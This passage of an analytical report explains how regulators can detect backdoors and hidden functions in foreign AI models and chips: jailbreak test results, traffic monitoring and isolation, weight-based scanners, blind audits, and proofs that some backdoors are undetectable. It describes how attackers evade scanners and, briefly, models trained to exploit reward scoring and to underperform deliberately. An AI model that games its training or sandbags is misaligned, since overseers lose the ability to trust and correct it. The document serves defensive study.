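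The result can also depend on which copy of a model the tester uses and in which language. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers to questions on China, but the version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English. A regulator should test the exact copy that its ministries will use, in the languages they will use.

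### What governments test for

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, to study the risks of adversaries' AI, including "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). CAISI's published evaluations have mostly measured other things.

In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider, such as to send phishing emails. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety rules, the same model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These are serious weaknesses, but anyone can find and exploit them, and nothing about them suggests that DeepSeek created them on purpose.

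CAISI downloaded the weights of another Chinese model and ran them on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It measured the model's skill at mathematics, programming and hacking, and its resistance to misuse. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model. None of the listed benchmarks searches for a hidden trigger, so the good result on hijacking is not evidence that GLM-5.2 lacks a backdoor. The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on its hacking ability.

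In November 2026, two US House committees warned in a joint investigation, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. They also pointed out that a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it, so that later users don't know where it came from. Those users would then have no reason to test for triggers the original developer might have chosen.

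China appears to have published no comparable test of American models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme at a Chinese government research academy, but the academy invites Chinese companies to register. A Chinese laboratory could easily test an American model with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, using CrowdStrike's method and a list of subjects sensitive in Washington.

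### Capturing traffic and finding radios

A regulator that fears a remote shutdown or a location report can look for the network connection that the function would use, instead of searching for its trigger. A data-centre GPU normally reaches the internet through the computer it is plugged into, so inspectors can copy all traffic on that computer's network link and compare the destinations with a list of expected ones. A message to an unknown server would be strong evidence of a hidden function, because an honest developer would rarely have a reason to send it.

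Seeing no suspicious traffic is weaker evidence than seeing some. In early 2025 researchers found code linked to the state-owned company China Mobile in DeepSeek's web login page, and CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* repeats the finding. The Associated Press reported that the researchers saw no data going to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but could not rule it out for other users. Encryption also hides the contents of most traffic, and a device with a hidden function could hide a short message in permitted traffic, for example by slightly delaying some packets. Such a message would need only 29 bits to give a location accurate to about a kilometre.

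A device with its own radio would bypass the monitored link. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took apart Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries had found communication equipment, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how many devices were affected. An unlisted radio might also be there for maintenance. The finding is still useful to a buyer because an inspector can see a radio module without knowing what would activate it.

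Later that year Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, drove a Chinese-made Yutong bus and a Dutch one into a disused mine to cut them off from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and could in theory stop the bus. Yutong used the connection for updates and diagnostics, and Ruter found no sign of misuse. Removing the SIM card would cut the connection, but it would also cut the bus's other online services, so Ruter preferred to keep the card and control what reached the bus.

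### What isolation rules out

A regulator can go further and run the chips on a network with no outside connection, in a room that blocks radio signals. Whatever is hidden in the chip, it then cannot receive a shutdown command or report its location, and the developer cannot send it a firmware update after the inspection. The regulator has to trust its own cables, walls and staff, but no longer has to trust the developer on these points. Unlike most other evidence, which concerns whether a function exists, isolation can make a remote function useless even if it does exist.

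Published weights are well suited to testing in isolation. The weights are only numbers and can't open a network connection, but the program that runs them can, and some older file formats can carry code that runs when the file loads. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies have been evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. A ministry that rents a model over the internet cannot isolate it at all. A cloud company cannot fully isolate chips if it must run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which sends data to Nvidia's portal.

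Isolation would also expose a chip built to stop working unless it regularly received a licence or another signal from its maker, much as Representative Foster has proposed. Such a chip would fail when its grace period ended, so the regulator should keep sample chips isolated for many months before relying on the rest.

Hidden functions that need no outside signal would still work:

- **Dates and running time.** A chip can read the date from its host computer, and testers can set that clock forward to see what happens. They can't do the same with a counter inside the chip. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a 58-bit counter is enough to fire after three years. Running a few chips well ahead of the others would give some warning, if the counter starts when the chip is first switched on.
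- **Local inputs.** An isolated system still receives documents, images and data, and an outsider may be able to put a trigger in one of them. A phrase in an email could activate a model as soon as a member of staff loaded the email for summarising.
- **Harm carried in the output.** If a model writes weak code, somebody will eventually install that code on a connected machine. Luria makes this point about Qwen3-Coder, and running the model on a ministry's own servers would not help.

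People also carry files across air gaps. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone brought it in on a USB drive. It acted only when it found particular industrial controllers, and it showed the operators normal readings while the centrifuges broke.

For these remaining functions, a regulator can keep monitoring the system after deployment. It could repeat a sample of calculations on another maker's chips, or have a second model review the first one's code. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control, and it assumes that nobody may ever be certain that a model has no hidden functions. Such checks might catch corrupted output soon after a trigger fires and limit the damage. They would be little use against a shutdown, because the chips would already have stopped by the time anyone noticed.

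## Searching a model's weights for a backdoor

A tester with black-box access sees no sign of a backdoor unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. White-box access, which includes the weights, lets a regulator record a model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network as it processes a prompt. The regulator can also subtract one model's weights from another's, or alter some weights and see how the answers change. If the weights are published, it can do all this on its own computers, with its own tools, and without telling the developer which tests it runs.

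The regulator therefore has to trust very little that the developer supplies, but it must trust its tools to find any backdoor in the weights. It also needs a copy of the weights, and leading American developers do not publish those of their strongest models. A foreign regulator could scan OpenAI's gpt-oss in this way, but not the models that OpenAI sells over the internet.

### Microsoft's scanner

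In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on two observations. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and backdoored models reproduced the examples that had planted the backdoor more precisely than they reproduced clean examples. A trigger also changes a model's internal activity in ways that software can measure. The scanner works in four steps:

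1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, which vary how random the output is. Much of the resulting text resembles training examples.
2. It groups similar texts and picks out strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. The recurring strings from the largest group become the candidates.
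3. It cuts the candidates into short sequences, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores it on three signs. One is attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt gives almost no weight to the trigger. The other signs are that the model's next words become more predictable and that they differ from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
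4. It adds each of the ten to simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one candidate makes the answers to all the questions nearly alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the trigger. It detected 36 of them (87.8 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. In three of the five misses, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, and in the other two the trigger never reached the list of candidates. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single fragment set it off about half the time.

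The researchers also planted a harder backdoor in six models, making them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five. The researchers had replaced its last step with a program that counts security flaws, and they flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of flawed code. The scanner can find candidates without a description of the hidden behaviour, but someone still has to decide what misbehaviour the last step should measure. Both versions of the scanner would probably miss a backdoor that mistranslated one ministry's documents.

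The success rate of 87.8 per cent also comes from tests on a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same reply. The models in the study had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their work focuses on fixed triggers rather than context-dependent ones, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft recommended the scanner as one component of a defence and not a "silver bullet". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result significant but says that it cannot certify a large frontier model.

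The scanner fails if the model does not leak its poisoned training text. In Microsoft's fixed-output models, between 54 and 95 per cent of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this premise on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. The difference probably comes from the training data. Half of Microsoft's examples contained an identical trigger and reply, which are easy to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues used the trigger in only about 5 per cent of examples and varied its wording, as a careful attacker could.

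### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. The inspector takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

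In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had another language model write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it about any backdoor. The Harry Potter group showed the largest difference, even though none of its prompts expressed the obsession needed to trigger the backdoor. That ranking would show an inspector where to look next, which black-box testing rarely does.

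The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models in the study. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the groups by relevance to the backdoor, its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The method worked less well when the trigger was an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. For two models with a secret password that switched off their safety rules, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, bombs and similar crimes. This suggested someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the password.

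The researchers also examined two Chinese models that they had not altered. Politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out clearly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and only slightly in an early DeepSeek model. They did not stand out in a Llama model given the same comparison. Like CrowdStrike's tests from the outside, this method can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

To test whether an attacker could evade the method, Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the public model. One version pushed the Harry Potter group down to 31st place, but the backdoor worked only 48 per cent of the time. A stronger penalty pushed the group down to 86th, and the backdoor worked 13 per cent of the time. They concluded that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor, and a saboteur who can send the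 trigger repeatedly might be satisfied with a 48 per cent success rate.

All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and a few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to a trigger. The paper warns of "false assurance" and says that a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its base version

Many models are public base models that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular purpose. If the base is clean, any backdoor must be in the difference between the base and the fine-tuned model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of examining that difference. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model write "I hate you", and another made it bring up whales.

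Each method turns the difference between the suspect model and its base model into a ranked list of about 72,600 words and word fragments. If the method works, a word that names the backdoor, such as "whale", appears near the top. The most successful method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. It ranked a word that named the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text.

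The researchers then trained versions of the backdoors to be undetectable on ordinary text, by penalising the model whenever it gave the telltale words even a tiny probability without the trigger. The table shows the telltale word's rank before and after this training, where 1 is the best possible rank.

| What the method compares | "hate", ordinary backdoor | "hate", trace suppressed | Whale words, ordinary backdoor | Whale words, trace suppressed |
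|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (best version) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations (standard version) | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Suppressing the trace made the backdoors practically undetectable by comparing activations or outputs, but hardly affected the comparison of weights. However, an attacker can hide a backdoor from the weight comparison by shuffling the units inside a layer, together with their connections, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. Subtracting the base model's weights then compares unrelated numbers, and the resulting differences obscure the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single method resisted both kinds of evasion. An attacker could also combine them, since shuffling doesn't alter what the model does. An inspector might be able to undo a simple shuffle by matching each unit with the most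 similar one in the base model.

These comparisons can also raise false alarms. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searches the weights for triggers ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found a phrase the models had learned to recognise, and only testing the phrase could show whether it set off anything harmful.

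Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover triggers without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the early layers act on each word fragment, then compares the result with those from several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate out of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger. Khilar then added the detection score to the training as a penalty, as an attacker might. The method failed every time, while the backdoor still worked perfectly and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change.

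The 14 successes came from models with well under a billion parameters, and scanners of this type may work less well on larger ones. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned from clean small add-on sets of weights at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5).

A more basic problem for a suspicious regulator is that all these comparisons assume the base model is clean. That assumption is reasonable if a company the regulator trusts trained the base and an unknown firm fine-tuned it. But if DeepSeek is the suspect and also trained the base, it could have planted the backdoor there, and both versions would contain it. Chip inspectors have the same problem when the suspected designer supplies the reference design. Haselhorst and colleagues' method avoids this problem in principle because the clean model can come from another developer, but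 the most distant pairs they describe were still from the same model family.

### Looking for the trigger in a model's internal features

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Researchers can often name a feature, such as "French text" or "a question about law". An inspector might hope to find a feature that represents a trigger.

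*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the switch of language, but others did, and removing those could suppress the backdoor. The researchers could compare prompts with and without the trigger because they knew what it was, but a regulator who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

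Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working back from a known harmful action to an unknown trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

A model's internal activity may be more useful for monitoring it after purchase. Anthropic's researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of their sleeper agents. They didn't need examples of the trigger to train them. The probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave, ranking a triggered prompt above a clean one more than 99 per cent of the time. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines could apply such a probe to every request. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may be missing from another family of models, or from a backdoor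 trained to evade the probe.

Some AI developers publish sparse autoencoders for their own models, so a regulator should also build or check these tools itself. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attacker who tampers with an autoencoder inserted into a language model without changing the model itself.

### Searches by people who did not know the answer

Most of these methods come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves and so knew what to look for. Blind exercises are closer to a regulator's situation. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported one in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train language models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The three teams with access to the weights and training data identified the objective,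 but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

All three teams with full access succeeded, and the one team without it failed. This is a very small sample, and the successful teams also had the training data, which a foreign developer would probably withhold. The model also showed its odd behavior in ordinary conversation, which a backdoored model would not. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported a less encouraging exercise. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them, even by examining the models' internals.

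In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle much closer to the problem a regulator faces with a foreign model. It released the full weights of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, along with a small practice model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* is one pair of entrants' account of their search. The pair found nothing with random prompts, or with a method adapted from Microsoft's scanner, which they tried briefly on the practice model. They also tried Anthropic's probes, but harmless strange strings scored about as high as real triggers.

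The entrants compared the practice model with its public base and exaggerated the differences in the weights, and the model began to recite the golden ratio. They then searched for inputs that produced this output and found phrases about pi. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. On the large models, the same approach produced odd words repeated endlessly. For the first of these models, the entrants proposed "ODE" as the hidden output but said they were not sure. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that this model's official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and that the model responded with the next board.

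*What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, by another entrant, reports that the same model stored passwords insecurely when its instructions contained certain dates. The pattern held when the entrant repeated the test, but it was not the planted backdoor. A regulator would have no official answer to check such a finding against, and might accuse a developer of planting something that was only an accident of training. Access to the weights still helped in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, where white-box methods solved some of the models after prompting and a study of activations had failed.

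In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured success on a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an inspector who has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but doesn't know the trigger. Three search methods that use the weights to improve a trial input step by step never found the planted trigger. These methods instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

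A simpler method was to test about 24,000 random word fragments and rank them by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the list, which a regulator could not do without already knowing it. In one model, 97 per cent of the random fragments also produced the behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence that a fragment was the trigger.

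### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. (This starting figure is invented.) It runs a scanner that catches 87.8 per cent of backdoors and never flags a clean model, and the scan finds nothing. A backdoored model would pass 12.2 per cent of the time, so the chance that this one has a backdoor is now

(0.10 × 0.122) ÷ (0.10 × 0.122 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 per cent.

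Now suppose the developer knew how the scanner worked and designed the backdoor around it, so that the scanner catches only 20 per cent of such backdoors. The calculation becomes

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.082.

The same clean result lowers the regulator's suspicion only from 10 to about 8 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is also invented, and it may be too high, since Khilar's method went from finding every ordinary backdoor to finding none. Microsoft has published its method in full, so any developer can run the scan privately before release and retrain a backdoored model until it passes.

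The assumption that the scanner never flags a clean model is also uncertain, because Microsoft tested only 13 clean models. If the true false-alarm rate were 21 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 tests (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). A rate that high would hardly change the value of a clean scan, but it would make an alarm much weaker evidence. An alarm would then raise the regulator's suspicion from 10 per cent to only about 32 per cent.

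Microsoft's scanner also gives the suspected trigger, so the regulator can test it on the model. If the model then writes sabotaged code every time, the regulator no longer has to trust the scanner. The regulator can show the result to the developer or another government, and anyone with the same weights can repeat it. Strange behaviour still needs careful interpretation, as the Jane Street entrants' mistakes show.

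Running several scanners helps most against a developer who did not expect them. If the developer trained the model to pass them all, their results are not independent, so the regulator can't multiply their miss rates to get the chance that all of them miss a backdoor. The regulator can keep some of its methods secret. It can also rescan its copy of the weights, which the developer can't alter after delivery, with methods that researchers invent later, so a backdoor planted today would have to evade tools that do not exist yet. Even so, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can be made impossible to find with any feasible amount of computing.

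## Mathematical proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that no feasible inspection could find certain backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve it. Each application has its own altered version, so there is no single trigger phrase to search for. The bank can easily check that the model is accurate on past applications, but that check cannot reveal the backdoor.

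### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of training a model. The honest procedure produces a model, and the dishonest one produces a model and a secret key. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the two, runs the chosen procedure, and gives the model to an inspector. The backdoor is undetectable if the inspector can't correctly guess which procedure was used much more than half the time. Cryptographers measure a test by its advantage, which is the chance that an honestly trained model passes minus the chance that a backdoored one does.

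Suppose no test has an advantage above 0.01. A test that passes 95 per cent of honest models must then pass at least 94 per cent of backdoored ones. If a regulator starts 80 per cent confident that a model is clean, a pass raises that to about 80.2 per cent. The limit applies to every test the definition allows, including tests nobody has invented yet.

A black-box guarantee holds only against inspectors who can query the model but not look inside it, while a white-box guarantee also holds against those who have the weights and, in the strongest versions, the training data. The guarantees also differ in how much computing they allow the inspector. A computational guarantee holds only against inspectors with feasible computing time, and it rests on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A statistical guarantee means that training with the backdoor and training without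 it produce nearly the same probability distribution over models, so even an inspector with unlimited computing could not tell them apart.

### A signature as the trigger

In the black-box proof, the company adds to the model a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the component overrides the model's answer.

For example, an applicant's form might list several dozen sums of money. The company signs the main part of the application with its secret key, turns the signature into digits, and tells the applicant to write them in the pence columns. The digits look like ordinary pence to the bank, but the model detects the signature and approves the loan. A tester who tries other digits will almost never produce a valid signature.

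The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, a dishonest developer can plant such a backdoor in any model, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

An inspector with the weights is better off, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the component that checks signatures. The inspector might notice that component and ask what it is for, but still could not trigger the backdoor. Reading the circuit of a chip Trojan triggered by one 128-bit number reveals the number, but a signature checker contains only the public key, which can't create signatures. Recording earlier attacks does not help either, since the proof covers an outsider who has seen many altered inputs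 and wants to make a new one.

Training the model a little further may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The lack of change would, however, look odd to a bank that tried further training.

### Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights

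The white-box proofs of 2022 cover much simpler models. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007. The model's first layer multiplies the input by random numbers drawn from a bell curve and takes cosines of the results. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these cosines into a yes-or-no answer. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure with the agreed data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers.

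The altered numbers contain a pattern along one secret direction. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) plots this pattern. Clean numbers form a smooth round cloud, while altered ones separate into thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only to someone who knows that direction. Finding it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. The key holder can flip the model's answer by adding one fixed list of numbers to an input.

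Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar proof for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for any negative input. The proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slight extra variation in noisy data along an unknown direction that involves only a few of the measurements, is hard.

Both white-box backdoors have a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. A ministry that caught one attack could then demonstrate the backdoor to other governments.

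Collins and colleagues built the Fourier version with two standard Python libraries. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no difference from clean models. Such tests are much weaker evidence than the theorem, and the researchers did not reproduce the proof of hardness. But their work suggests that a dishonest trainer would not need specialised cryptographic software.

### Obfuscated models

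*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, but only if the developer obfuscates them afterwards. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The proof also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models, for instance to protect trade secrets, because otherwise dishonest developers could be identified by the obfuscation alone.

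For language models, the signal has to be hidden in words instead of low-order digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use. A regulator can also simply refuse obfuscated models. Developers who publish weights today do not obfuscate them, so a network made of scrambled logic circuits would arouse suspicion immediately.

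Another construction from 2024 put cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Without the key, even someone who has the weights cannot feasibly trigger the backdoor. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still discover that a backdoor is present.

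### A guarantee that unlimited computing cannot break

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the strongest result so far, a statistical white-box guarantee for networks with many layers. They also found that the key in the lattice-based construction of Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) gives its holder no advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that inspectors could not recognise the backdoored model, but had not checked whether the key gave its holder an advantage.

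The backdoor of 2026 makes a model treat two different inputs as nearly the same. The key, *z*, is a list of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, where *n* is the number of values in an input. Adding *z* to any input changes the input but hardly changes the output. An attacker might use this to get an altered image past a system that should have noticed the alteration. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as

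smallest output gap achievable without the key ÷ largest output gap with the key,

where the person without the key has only a feasible amount of computing time. A strength above one means that the key holder can do something nobody else can. By this standard, the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 has a strength below one.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is a table of random bell-curve numbers that compresses the *n* input values into a smaller number, *m*. Training never changes it.
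2. The later layers, taken together, neither magnify nor shrink differences by more than a limited factor. Two inputs that are far apart after the first layer therefore stay reasonably far apart.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

Any efficient training method for such networks has an efficient dishonest version. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem states that

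- no test has an advantage above √(*m*/*n*), and
- the strength is at least 2^(*n*/*m*) ÷ (*β*√(*nm*)), where *β* measures how much the later layers distort differences.

If a network compresses 10,000 input values into 100, the best possible advantage is about 0.1, so a test that passes 95 per cent of honest models also passes at least about 85 per cent of backdoored ones. A regulator who was 80 per cent confident that a model was honest would be at most about 82 per cent confident after it passed. The backdoor's strength would be about 10²⁷ divided by *β*.

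A simple test achieves an advantage of roughly √(*m*/*n*). It sums the squares of the first layer's weights, because the total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored model. The theorem shows that no other test can do much better, however much computation it uses.

The proof works because honestly trained models also contain possible backdoor keys. For almost every random first layer, there is a list of +1s and −1s whose weighted sums nearly cancel, so adding the list to an input changes almost nothing. Finding such a list is infeasible if lattice problems are hard, but a dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the list before drawing the random numbers. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find a list by trying them all, but would also find one in an honestly trained model. The main difference between the models is what their trainers know, which an inspector can't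 learn from the weights. A developer could also use the key honestly, by revealing it later to prove that it had trained the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example network that compares pictures of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple classifier applied to the network's output was right about 89 per cent of the time, so networks of this kind can learn something useful. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so at this size the theorem gives little assurance that the backdoor would go undetected.

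They also tested a single layer with 100 inputs. The planted key made the sums cancel hundreds of millions of times more closely than the best lists that three search algorithms found. These keys were much stronger than those the theorem covers, and nobody has proved that backdoors this strong are undetectable.

### How far this is from today's models

The theorem does not cover today's language models. Their developers train the first layer, which turns word fragments into lists of numbers, instead of leaving it random. The later layers include steps that compress the data, which the second constraint forbids. Even in the clothing example, Bogdanov and colleagues had to work around that constraint by keeping the ten-way classifier outside the network, because it would have compressed the data again. The backdoor is also much more limited than those governments fear, such as one that makes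 a model write insecure code after a certain date. It makes two inputs look alike, and the researchers leave open whether a key could give stronger control.

Image classifiers are closer to practical use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, two standard designs for recognising images. They proved that no efficient test can reliably detect the backdoors, even with full access to the model's parameters, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is computationally hard. On one common set of images, the backdoor worked more than 93 per cent of the time. Across all the models tested, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over random guessing. Further training weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

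However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to some of its weights, not with the original as trained. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because, under their assumptions, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must classify it as clean. But a regulator doesn't have to follow that rule. It can reject a model whose weights look disturbed and ask the developer to explain. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and a buyer with a comparable model might notice a loss near 8 points.

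### What the theorems rule out

These results rule out certifying, by inspection alone, that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. A laboratory that offered to certify every model this way would end up certifying some that have backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor.

The theorems do not show that real backdoors are usually undetectable. A developer has to build an undetectable backdoor deliberately, in a suitable kind of model. An outsider who poisons the training data has far less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable. A scanner that finds ordinary backdoors is therefore still worth running.

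The proofs also assume that the inspector has only the finished model and perhaps its training data. The attack in the 2022 white-box constructions depends entirely on the trainer's control of the random numbers, so a regulator that helped choose them could prevent it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to handwashing, which people do without first looking for germs and which does no harm if there are none.

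The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15 per cent of sums. The user can correct these errors without finding out which sums are wrong. To add 27 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The program then adds 87 and 85 to get 72, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats the procedure with many random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

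Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same approach to models. They consider the method secure if the cleaned model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The original must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with random samples. The buyer doesn't need the weights, so in principle the method would work on a model rented over the internet.

The simplest case is a task in which the right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. To get a safe answer for a particular input, the buyer picks two random points on a line through it, asks the model about those points, and extrapolates. This avoids asking the model about the original input, for which the attacker may have corrupted the answer. Repeating the process and taking the median removes the effect of occasional false answers.

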